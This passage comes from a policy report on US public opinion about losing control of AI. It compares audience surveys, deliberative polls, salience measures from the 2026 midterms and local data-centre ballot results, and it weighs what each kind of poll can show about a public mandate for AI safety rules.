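|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the arguments changed their estimates more. They hadn't started out noticeably less worried than everyone else, so the pattern isn't just due to their having more room to move up. However, Kestin and Soares asked how familiar people had been with the arguments only after the event. Someone surprised by an argument might then have decided they had known little beforehand, which would produce some of the same pattern. The fall in experts' estimates came from two people.

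The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and before anyone spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their average starting estimate was about twice the 24% that Americans gave in AI Impacts' experiment. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they were included and none had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

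Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the arguments. Random changes are an unlikely explanation, since nearly five times as many people moved up as down. But people may have felt it was polite or expected to agree with the talk, even in an anonymous survey. The event also had no opposing speaker. Kestin raised objections, and Soares, who believes the danger is extreme, answered them. A useful comparison would send half of a random sample to this event and the other half to one where a sceptic gave the talk and took questions.

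The Harvard audience became more worried about AI, while participants in the two deliberative polls on chatbots and public services became more positive about it. These results are compatible because what people conclude depends on which part of the subject they learn about. The same person can learn that AI is useful for placing refugees and that a much more powerful system might be hard to stop. The results do rule out the popular claims that fear of AI is mostly ignorance and that anyone who studies AI comes to fear it.

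### Whether the public would reach the same conclusions

Critics of deliberative polling argue that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. The usual protection is to have people on opposing sides approve the text and to let participants question experts from both sides. Hewitt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the briefings in earlier polls weren't badly slanted. They asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six chatbots. Most discussed a topic from four of Stanford's deliberative polls, and the rest discussed travel. Unlike the travel group, people who discussed a poll topic tended to change their views in the same direction as the polls' participants, even though they hadn't read Stanford's briefings. But the chatbots may have learned from the published briefings and results, or may share the outlook of the academics who write such material.

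A balanced briefing is harder to write on loss of control than on taxes. Experts disagree about whether AI takeover is a realistic danger, and giving each side ten pages could suggest to participants that the odds are about even, though giving one side only two pages would be worse. Organisers could let each camp write its own briefing, then randomly assign half the discussion groups to read one first and half to read the other first. If both halves ended up supporting the same safeguards, it would be hard to attribute that support to the briefing.

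Another objection is that people who agree to give up a weekend for politics differ from people who decline. Organisers can compare the two groups' answers to the first questionnaire and weight for any differences. This shows whether the groups started with similar opinions, but not whether they would have changed them in the same way. Suppose one invited person in five takes part, and support among participants rises from 50% to 60%. Fishkin's claim holds only if the other four would have responded to the arguments as the fifth did. If they wouldn't have changed their minds at all, support in the whole public would rise to only 52%. Most people invited to ordinary surveys also don't take part (the Maryland survey's response rate was 7.9%), but those surveys take 20 minutes instead of two days, so willingness to take part probably depends less on interest in politics.

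Social pressure may also influence answers in deliberative polls, where participants' opinions converge. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation of participants' answers, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31. After conversations with a chatbot, the spread grew by about 0.1 and the party gap didn't narrow. So talking to other people, and not information alone, seems to bring opinions together.

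People might converge because they heard good arguments or because they didn't want to stand out. In an experiment described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank during discussion, and it shrank most among people who had first used an AI program to think through their own views. People who have prepared are presumably harder to pressure, so this result slightly favours the explanation that they heard good arguments. In any case, a fall of 0.13 on an 11-point scale leaves most of the disagreement in place, and participants fill in the final questionnaire individually.

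Group influence also makes the results less precise. Organisers can check for it by measuring whether final answers are more similar within groups than between them. If groups have ten members and their final answers correlate at 0.05, the variance of the overall result rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.45. Stanford's 202 national participants would then give the same precision as about 139 people answering independently.

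The last objection, that real voters haven't deliberated, is true and has no good answer within the method. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a proposal by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a national "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups a few weeks before an election. Until something like that happens, voters will hear about AI from campaigns, advertisements and the news. A legislator who votes for a policy because a deliberative poll supported it may be acting on the better-informed opinion and still lose the next election over it. Lukensmeyer (2026) is more hopeful, arguing from three American case studies that people are willing to accept what well-designed deliberative bodies decide. But Lukensmeyer also warns that representative participants and accountable organisers are hard to secure, and that the approach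 may not scale to national politics.

### Choosing a method

The main drawback of having respondents learn more is the time it takes. The Maryland survey took its respondents about 400 hours in total. A deliberative poll with 500 participants and 12 hours of briefings and discussion would take 6,000 hours, fifteen times as many. At $25 an hour, paying participants would cost about $150,000, compared with $10,000 for the survey. The organisers would also have to pay for travel, experts, a control group and 50 moderators.

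Holding the discussions online avoids travel, and software can replace human moderators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison on Stanford's platform in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate at once, but that automated summaries tend to leave out unusual views and understate disagreements. The unusual views might be the important ones when the topic is loss of control.

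Some cheaper substitutes sacrifice too much representativeness. CIP, a non-profit organisation, runs online dialogues in which people from many countries respond to each other's ideas. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and about 66% of them thought AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. That question is closely related to loss of control, but two thirds of participants were under 35 and all were recruited through Prolific. CIP warns against treating the dialogue as a representative poll.

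Simulated participants are less reliable than real ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Of the real panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% did after three days of discussion. When language models played the panel, using records from real survey respondents, support for resuming ended between 31% and 49%, so a government relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that a majority wanted to stop.

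The right method depends on what policymakers still have to decide. If a bill on loss of control already exists, a survey that briefs respondents first can test opinion on its main clauses in a few weeks. The survey should describe each measure precisely, for example a duty to prove before release that a system will accept shutdown. It should also name a real drawback, question a random part of the sample without the briefing, and offer "don't know" as an answer. Using two briefings by different authors would add little to the survey's cost.

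A deliberative poll is worth the money when there is at least a year to prepare and the decision involves a trade-off that few people have considered, such as accepting slower medical research in return for a lower risk of losing control of AI. It makes most sense after a briefed survey in which the two briefings led to different answers. If support for a safeguard is about 75% whichever briefing people read, a legislator probably won't learn much more from a weekend of discussion.

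A citizens' assembly is better at drafting proposals than at measuring support for them, since a random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. On loss of control, it could be useful to have members of the public draft proposals, because most polls have tested policies that campaigners or legislators wrote. Surveying the audience at a talk is nearly free and can help speakers learn which arguments persuade newcomers, but policymakers have no reason to pay for it.

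Whoever commissions a deliberative poll should set aside money to interview the participants and the control group again after six months. If the participants have returned to their original views by then, a legislator shouldn't expect a public debate on loss of control to change opinion for long.

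## Checking priority and votes

Someone can want a safeguard against loss of control and still vote for a candidate who opposes it, because the price of food matters more to them. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, above all when voting. It matters to legislators because they seldom lose a seat for ignoring a preference that doesn't affect how people vote. Pollsters measure salience by asking an open question, having people choose one issue from a list, or having them rate one issue by itself. Around the US midterm elections of November 2026, the three methods gave very different results for AI and data centres.

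### Three ways to measure salience

In July, Pew Research Center asked 2,779 registered voters an open question about the one issue they would "most like to hear the candidates running for Congress" in their district discuss (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first with 29%, followed by government ethics and reform (9%), immigration (7%) and healthcare (5%). Foreign policy and Trump each got 4%. Pew listed every answer that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI wasn't among them. The issues voters want to hear discussed may differ from those that decide their vote.

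The lowest figure comes from a list of options in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan: "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." Mills gives neither the question nor the other options. Two polls from shortly before the election found similarly low figures for data centres. In NBC News's October poll, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. In an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot.ai, described in Lundry (2026), *Data Center Doldrums*, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, putting them 14th out of 15.

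Exit polls asked voters to rate the issue by itself, and the figures were far higher. In NBC's poll, 23% considered it a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% a major one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

| Method | Poll | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Pew, July | Any issue | AI not among answers given by 4% or more |
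| One choice from a list | NBC News, October | AI data centres | 3% |
| One choice from a list | TrueDot.ai, October | Data centres | 3% |
| One choice from a list | Cygnal, November | AI | 1% |
| Rating | NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centres | 56% crucial or major |
| Rating | AP Voter Poll, November | AI data centres | About 25% crucial |

It is unclear what the NBC exit poll question was about. Lundry gives the subject as "AI and data centers", but Reason gives it as "AI data centers". With the first wording, voters who feared for their jobs or thought AI could escape control had a reason to call the issue crucial. With the second, they would have been rating the importance of data centers alone.

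### Why the methods disagree

TrueDot.ai ran a split-ballot experiment that explains part of the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of that whole half, 33% said data centres influenced their vote. With about 976 people in each half, the 24-point difference is far too large to be chance. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did.

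Voters could also rate every issue highly. In NBC's exit poll, 90% rated government corruption as a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran, 73% of immigration enforcement and 56% of AI and data centres. On average, voters gave one of these top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. The 56% is therefore consistent with AI deciding very few votes.

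Lists have the opposite problem, because they count only a voter's first choice. They also treat issues as separate when voters may not. Reason argues that people angry about data centres are mainly angry about electricity prices, so many of them would pick the cost of living from a list. Voters also can't pick an issue that isn't on the list. Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) asked 1,500 people in August which of eleven issues should be the top priority for Congress. AI wasn't among them, so a voter who cared only about AI would have had to choose another issue, such as national security, or answer "unsure".

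An adviser can best judge whether a legislator could lose their seat over a vote on an AI bill by using a list or a question like TrueDot.ai's second version. A rating is better for finding out whether voters would notice the bill. None of these polls measured the salience of loss of control separately, but loss of control can hardly have been the top issue for more people than AI as a whole was.

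Voters can give an issue low priority and still take a side on it. Respondents to Cygnal's post-election poll also said which industries Democrats should crack down on, and they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters and found the same pattern. These voters preferred the progressive position on AI to the conservative one by a double-digit margin (Navigator Research, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026), but inflation came first among their motivations, followed by healthcare, corruption, immigration and the Iran war (Xu, Tang and Smedley, *The Receipts*, 2026).

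This combination weakens the public's influence on legislation. A legislator who votes against a popular AI safeguard risks little at the next election, while companies that would have to comply with it are certain to notice the vote. Congressional staff apparently also thought the electoral risk was small. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior staff thought AI or data centres would be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

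### The local votes on data centres

Voters also decided some questions about data centres directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. On 3 November, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The one exception among the 41 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Lundry, who built a separate tracker, counts 46 wins for restriction out of 47.

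The two counts are consistent. Both include 13 defeats for measures that favoured data centres, and both have Harwood as the only exception, so the six extra measures in Lundry's count must all be restrictions that passed. At least three were in Maine, where Ballotpedia lists three moratoriums and one partial ban, and Lundry lists seven moratoriums. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), started from Ballotpedia's list and added measures from sources including county election offices and local news. It collected Maine's results from each town because the state doesn't report local questions centrally.

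The side favoring restriction won 73% of about 260,000 votes, and its median share was 77%, but its share varied with the kind of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a tax incentive | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
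| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedure for approving developments | 5 | 51% |

Lundry also reports that support for restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures whose text mentioned data centres and 64% in the nine whose text didn't, and concludes that using the words mattered. The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Harwood, where only about 25% of 430 voters backed the restriction, is one of the nine, and without it their average is 69%. All five measures on procedure are among the nine, and the other four must have averaged about 80%, more than the measures that named data centres. (These may be the four rezonings that voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned by about that margin.) The nine probably averaged less because five of them proposed a procedure, and the missing words may have made little difference.

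Grove City, Ohio, approved a requirement for a public vote on large developments with only 55%, while its neighbours were banning data centres by large majorities. The difference should interest anyone drafting AI legislation, because safety tests, audits and licences are also procedures rather than bans. But five measures in small places are weak evidence, and only 627 people voted on the one in Sprigg Township, Ohio.

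These voters also did not represent the country. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a developer has plans or residents have organised against one, and 21 of the 47 measures were in Ohio. Even so, the results were close to national opinion. NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

### Whether those votes were about AI

A town that bans data centres doesn't stop anyone from building a more powerful AI system, because the developer can go to another town. Local concerns therefore gave voters much better reasons to support a ban than AI risk did. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists concerns about water and electricity use, land use, noise, and pressure on local grids. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15%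 strain on the grid, and 13% water use. "Harms from AI" could include job losses, surveillance, and misinformation, so presumably only some of that 15% had loss of control in mind. OpenAI has an interest in showing that people object to the bills more than to the technology, but other polls with different sponsors also suggest that they do.

One of them is a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry also describes. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. So at least 25% of voters opposed a local data centre but not data centres nationally. If people mainly wanted to slow AI down, the location would matter much less.

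Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% of the same group would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, so at least about a quarter wanted AI development to continue but didn't support a data centre near them.

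AI still played some part in the votes. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, argues that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Resentment of politicians also mattered, since 28% told TrueDot.ai that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

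The ballots are strong evidence that people in those places didn't want data centres there, but weak evidence of their views on AI in general and almost no evidence of their views on loss of control. The opposition to data centres may also be conditional, since it fell by a third in the AI Policy Institute's June survey when the alternative included safeguards.

### Candidates and AI money

The results of House and Senate races are even harder to interpret because voters chose between candidates with positions on dozens of issues. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

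Campaigners will probably quote South Carolina's race most. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the Republican senator Darlene Graham received $4.5 million of AI money and lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". But the advertisements also accused Graham of being Trump's puppet and of neglecting living costs, and Xu and colleagues describe the Democratic majority in Congress that year as the biggest for half a century. The result can't show which charge moved voters, or whether Graham would have lost without any of them.

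Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. Judging whether this hurt them requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who survived similar races. If that share was also 87%, being a booster made no difference. If it was 70%, a random group of 15 losers would still include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight. Newsweek also reports that two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, "or 60 percent". Two of five is 40%, and Newsweek gets 60% only by including Graham, whom it counts because of donations rather than a booster score.

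Candidates who campaigned against data centres won some prominent races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) names the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Sherrod Brown, who called his opponent "the face of data centers", won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Neither fact proves much. Candidates choose their advertisements to suit the race, so those in harder races may have been more willing to try a new issue. Reason attributes the weaker results to Republicans having also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to attack.

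Voters had even less chance to choose a party for its AI safety policy. On Newsweek's scorecard, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest share for any of the 12 issues. If both candidates in a race take similar positions on preventing loss of control, the result can't show what voters think of those positions, however strongly they feel.

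A conjoint experiment could isolate the effect of a candidate's position on an AI safety law by randomly varying invented candidates' party, plan for prices and position on the law. The change in support when only the AI position changes would show how many votes that position could change, at least among people who had just read about it, though many voters in a real campaign would never hear of it.

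### When a popular policy reaches the ballot

An issue poll can badly overstate support for a policy, even when people vote on that policy directly. For years, polls have found that more than 80% of Americans favour background checks on all gun sales. In November 2016, Nevada and Maine put versions of that policy on the ballot. It passed in Nevada with 50.4% of the vote and failed in Maine with 48.2%, although its supporters outspent their opponents in both states.

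The poll question's agree/disagree format explains some of the gap. This format typically adds about 14 points, and without them 85% would be about 71%, which still leaves a gap of more than 20 points.

Turnout can't account for much of it. If gun owners are 30% of adults and 75% of them favour the checks, compared with 90% of everyone else, overall support is about 85%. Even if high turnout made gun owners half of all voters, support would fall only to about 82%.

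The campaigns probably did more. A poll describes background checks in a sentence, but opponents had months to object to the details of the measure. In Maine they argued that it would make criminals of hunters who lent each other rifles. Many voters could picture that more easily than a crime the measure might prevent. People who are unsure about a complicated measure also tend to vote no, which keeps existing law in place.

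The National Rifle Association and many Republican politicians also opposed the measures. Hillary Clinton got 47.9% in Nevada and 47.8% in Maine, within 3 points of the share for background checks in both states. Many Republicans who would have told a pollster they supported the checks seem to have voted with their party. Washington State had approved a similar measure with 59% two years earlier, so the drop from poll support to votes can vary.

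### Whether support for AI rules would shrink

Support for restricting data centres didn't shrink. The median vote for restriction, 77%, was almost the same as the share of exit-poll respondents who opposed a local data centre. In Ohio, Trapnell reports, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% in favour of a temporary ban on new ones, and the state's voters then backed restriction in all 21 local measures. An adviser therefore has two precedents with opposite results, and has to decide which is closer to the case of rules against loss of control.

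Like the data centre measures, they would have the advantage that the parties haven't yet taken opposing sides. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centres. A national campaign could quickly divide voters over AI rules, especially if Trump made opposing them a test of loyalty.

In other ways, background checks are the closer comparison. Residents who reject a data centre benefit immediately, and most of the loss falls on a company and on people who might have worked there. A law requiring safety tests protects people from something most of them have never experienced. Opponents would have plenty of money to attack its details and to tell voters that China would overtake the United States, an argument that already reduces support for caution considerably in polls.

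If support fell by 35 points, as it did for background checks, the 78% who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's survey would become 43%. A fall of 15 points would leave 63%. Either fall would leave the 48% who chose a pause in Public First's poll short of a majority, though some undecided people might join them. These are stress tests rather than forecasts, but they are a reasonable way to compare policies. Mandatory standards could keep majority support through a fairly hard opposition campaign, while a pause might lose as soon as it faced serious opposition.

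The United States doesn't hold national referendums, so most AI rules will never face one. Legislators still need to know how support would hold up against opponents' arguments, because opponents would use the same arguments against legislators at the next election.

### How quickly priority can change

Voters may care about AI and still rank it low because other issues are more urgent. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters thought the economy was the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 thought it was the state of democracy. In a year with stable prices and no war in Iran, AI could move up the list even if nobody worried about it more.

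An event can also push an issue up the list within weeks. Hardly any Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem before 11 September 2001, but nearly half did in a Gallup poll the following month. That share fell considerably over the next year, and by then Congress had passed far-reaching laws.

Data centres rose as an issue more slowly, without a single dramatic event. Reason describes them as "a practical non-issue" as late as 2025. By August 2026, 67% of likely voters polled by Cygnal had heard at least a good amount about new data centres, 17 points more than in May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* notes that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Politicians had started to act even though only a few per cent of voters would call data centres their top issue.

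The autumn of 2026 partly tested whether the same could happen with loss of control. Rogue agents and warnings from AI leaders were in the news from September, but AI was still at the bottom of Cygnal's list in November. Those incidents had done little visible harm to ordinary people, and they competed for attention with inflation and a war. An incident that cut off a city's electricity might have a very different effect.

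A legislator shouldn't dismiss a large majority just because few people base their vote on the issue. After a serious incident, voters would probably ask who had opposed the safeguards, and a vote that did an incumbent no harm in 2026 could become the main charge against them. Pollsters can look for early signs of a shift by repeating the same open-ended question every month and publishing how many people name AI, even when the figure is only 1%. They should also record what worries those people about AI, so that a rise in anger about electricity bills isn't mistaken for a rise in fear of losing control.

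## Which claims about a public mandate a poll can support

Political scientists have rejected most claims by politicians that winning an election gives them a mandate for their policies, and their objections also apply to polls.

### What a mandate requires

In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, Dahl (1988) took the theory of mandates from the political scientist Stanley Kelley. Under the theory, an election gives the winner a mandate if it sends a policy message clear enough to follow, the message reflects voters' stable views, and more than a bare majority shares those views. Governments should also, under the theory, avoid major changes, except in emergencies, until voters have had a chance to consider them in an election.

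Most claims of a public mandate fail because an election shows which candidate people preferred but not why. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon won landslides in 1964 and 1972, and large majorities of the voters who cared about the issues supported some of their main policies. But no more than 21% of survey respondents gave any of those policies as a reason to like the winner or his party.

Nobody can claim a mandate on AI from the November 2026 midterms either, since few voters said AI drove their vote. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that in late September, Senator Bernie Sanders was still urging candidates to "start talking about" a ban on superintelligence. If most candidates hadn't taken a position on the ban, voters could hardly have authorised it by choosing between them.

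Polls avoid part of this problem because pollsters can ask about one policy at a time. Kelley thought surveys had made it possible to discover voters' reasons, and so to check a claimed mandate. Dahl accepted this in principle but thought careful analysis would often fail to support the winner's claim.

The opposing view is that representatives should follow a large and steady majority even if no election was fought over the issue. Voice of the People is a non-profit that wants the public to have more influence on Congress. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties supported a new federal agency to regulate AI in its surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive districts. If Democrats and Republicans agree and Congress still does nothing, it's reasonable to question whether Congress is representing them.

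Critics reply that representatives shouldn't be bound by majority opinion, and that the public may not want them to be. Edmund Burke argued that representatives owe voters their own judgement, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that representatives bound by instructions couldn't make the compromises that legislation usually needs. As for what the public wants, Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 65% to 84% of Democrats and 60% to 85% of Republicans thought it very or extremely important for news outlets to report the majority's view before Congress votes. Wanting that view reported is a weaker demand than wanting Congress to follow it.

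A sensible middle position is that legislators who vote against a steady majority should have to explain why. They need a better explanation if people have already considered the alternatives and the drawbacks.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A poll can't show how likely an AI takeover is. Averaging many people's guesses works well when each person knows something relevant and their mistakes are unrelated. Most people know little about how AI systems work, and they hear the same news, so they probably err in the same direction. The Argument's finding that 27% of voters said extinction was likely is therefore evidence only of what voters believe.

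Polls are much better evidence of how much risk people will accept, whom they trust to decide, and what they would give up for safety. The results on trust are fairly clear. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 70% of likely voters distrusted technology companies to give safety enough priority, and 12% trusted them. When MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) asked Massachusetts voters who should enforce state rules on powerful AI, 72% chose the attorney general or a separate state agency, and 13% chose the companies.

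An accepted limit on risk can sometimes settle a policy even when experts disagree about the odds. US environmental regulators generally try to keep the extra lifetime cancer risk from a pollutant below about 1 in 10,000. If the public wanted a similar limit on the risk of human extinction, it wouldn't matter much whether the risk was 1% or 10%, since both are at least a hundred times too high. (Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade, Common Dreams reports.) The odds would still matter to someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, which is below the limit.

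The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein are the best-known opponents in an old dispute over whether public fear deserves any weight when people know so little. In the late 1970s Slovic and colleagues had different groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The League's members considered nuclear power risky because an accident could be catastrophic and because they would have no control over it, even though they thought it killed few people in a normal year. Slovic concluded that ordinary people's judgements of risk include values that a count of expected deaths leaves out.

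Sunstein thinks much of this fear is mistaken. People tend to neglect probability when an outcome is vivid, and a single well-publicised incident can cause widespread alarm that leads to a costly law. He thinks governments should rely mainly on experts and cost–benefit analysis, and answer unfounded fears with information. In a 2006 review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Slovic and three co-authors objected that this approach treats people's values as errors.

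AI takeover has nearly all the features that made people fear nuclear power. Slovic would count some of the fear of AI takeover as a legitimate objection to having a catastrophic risk imposed on people, while Sunstein would suspect that people were overestimating the danger. But Sunstein's remedy, cost–benefit analysis, is hard to apply here because experts don't agree on the probability of a takeover, and many of them work for companies with a stake in the answer.

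Policymakers therefore have good reason to give public judgement some weight despite the public's limited knowledge. Patients can refuse an operation without knowing how to perform it, because they bear the risk. Similarly, people can have a say in whether a company may endanger them without understanding how it trains its AI systems. This argument doesn't extend to technical matters, such as which test best shows that a system will accept shutdown.

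A split-ballot experiment could help separate values from mistakes. A pollster could tell random groups that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, then ask all of them about the same ban. If support rose with the odds, respondents would be taking probability into account. If support was the same in every group, they might be neglecting probability, as Sunstein expects, or they might consider even the smallest of these risks unacceptable. The pollster would have to ask respondents for their reasons to find out which.

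### Five claims and the evidence each needs

People who cite polls on AI usually make one of five claims, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People are concerned | Similar results from independent pollsters who offered "don't know" | Strong |
| They prefer some oversight to none | A forced choice that includes the case against rules | Strong |
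| They prefer a named policy to its real rivals | A choice between all the serious options, described accurately | Moderate for safety standards, weak for a ban |
| They accept its costs | Continued support after the pollster names a specific loss | Weak |
| They would reward or punish politicians over it | A high rank among voters' issues, or experiments with candidates | Very weak |

Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the next. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* is good evidence for the second claim, because it used a probability sample and found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But someone could give that answer and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

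A mandate for a particular bill requires that the third and fourth claims be true and that the support last. The fifth claim is a separate matter because it concerns how a legislator's vote might hurt them in an election. People can authorise a policy without it deciding how they vote, and some may punish a politician over a policy whose drawbacks they have never considered.

Campaigners sometimes present evidence for the second claim as if it supported the fifth. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists a result in which 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The description of the candidate includes a good reason to prefer them but leaves out their party and their views on prices. The result shows that people like the idea of regulation, but not that they would vote for it.

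### Testing two opposite claims

"Voters want Congress to ban superintelligence" is a claim of the third kind. The two main polls behind it were published in autumn 2026. Data for Progress found that voters supported the proposal by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar by 68% to 25%, with 63% of Republicans in favour. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and Mousicos reports that 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

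The claim that the public doesn't care about loss of control usually rests on polls in which few voters choose AI as their most important issue. Applying the seven checks reveals problems with both claims.

| Check | "Voters want a ban" | "The public doesn't care" |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Over 1,300 likely voters and 1,000 registered voters, enough to rule out sampling error | Several pollsters with different sponsors agree that few people put AI first |
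| Wording | Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban | The questions were about AI or data centres, not loss of control |
| Answers offered | People could only support or oppose, with no milder rule to choose | People could often name only one issue, so a close second counted for nothing |
| Existing opinions | Few people had considered a ban before September | About a third of a small sample named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction |
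| Job loss | Some supporters may mainly want to protect jobs | More people raise job loss than takeover |
| Learning more | Nobody has held a deliberative poll on a ban | Nobody has held one on loss of control |
| Priority | Very few people vote on AI | The claim is close to correct about votes |

The poll's wording also differs from the bill's. Bryson Gillette described AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would also ban systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some current systems arguably meet that definition, so a person could oppose superintelligence and still think the bill goes too far.

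The downsides of a ban are also missing from the published results. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the bill, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Those benefits may not arrive, but voters would hear about them in any campaign over a ban. When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards as an alternative, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI, although that ban was broader than one on superintelligence.

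At most, polls support the claim that most American voters oppose companies building superintelligence and say they would support a ban. Polls haven't shown that voters prefer a ban to strict safety standards or would accept its downsides.

The Massachusetts survey offers useful evidence for the opposite claim. It asked the 65% of voters who were more concerned than excited about AI to describe their main concern in their own words. Of these, 32% mentioned jobs or the economy, 15% gave answers that MassINC classed as misuse and abuse of power, which included AI taking over, and 8% gave answers about human impact, which included threats to humanity. The last two categories together make up about 15% of all voters, so at most that share raised takeover or a threat to humanity unprompted. The true share is probably much lower, since both categories covered other worries too. But 84% of voters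 nationally agreed with the AI Policy Institute that Congress should deal with the risk of losing control of AI.

The second claim would be accurate if it said, "Most Americans say they are concerned about losing control of AI when a pollster raises it, but few bring it up themselves and very few base their vote on it."

### How well legislators guess

Before rejecting a flawed poll, an adviser has to compare it with the alternative, which is often a legislator's own impression of what voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, tested these impressions using 3,765 surveys of American politicians from 2012 and 2014. They asked candidates and officeholders, mostly at state level, what share of their constituents held a given view, then compared the answers with estimates from a large public survey.

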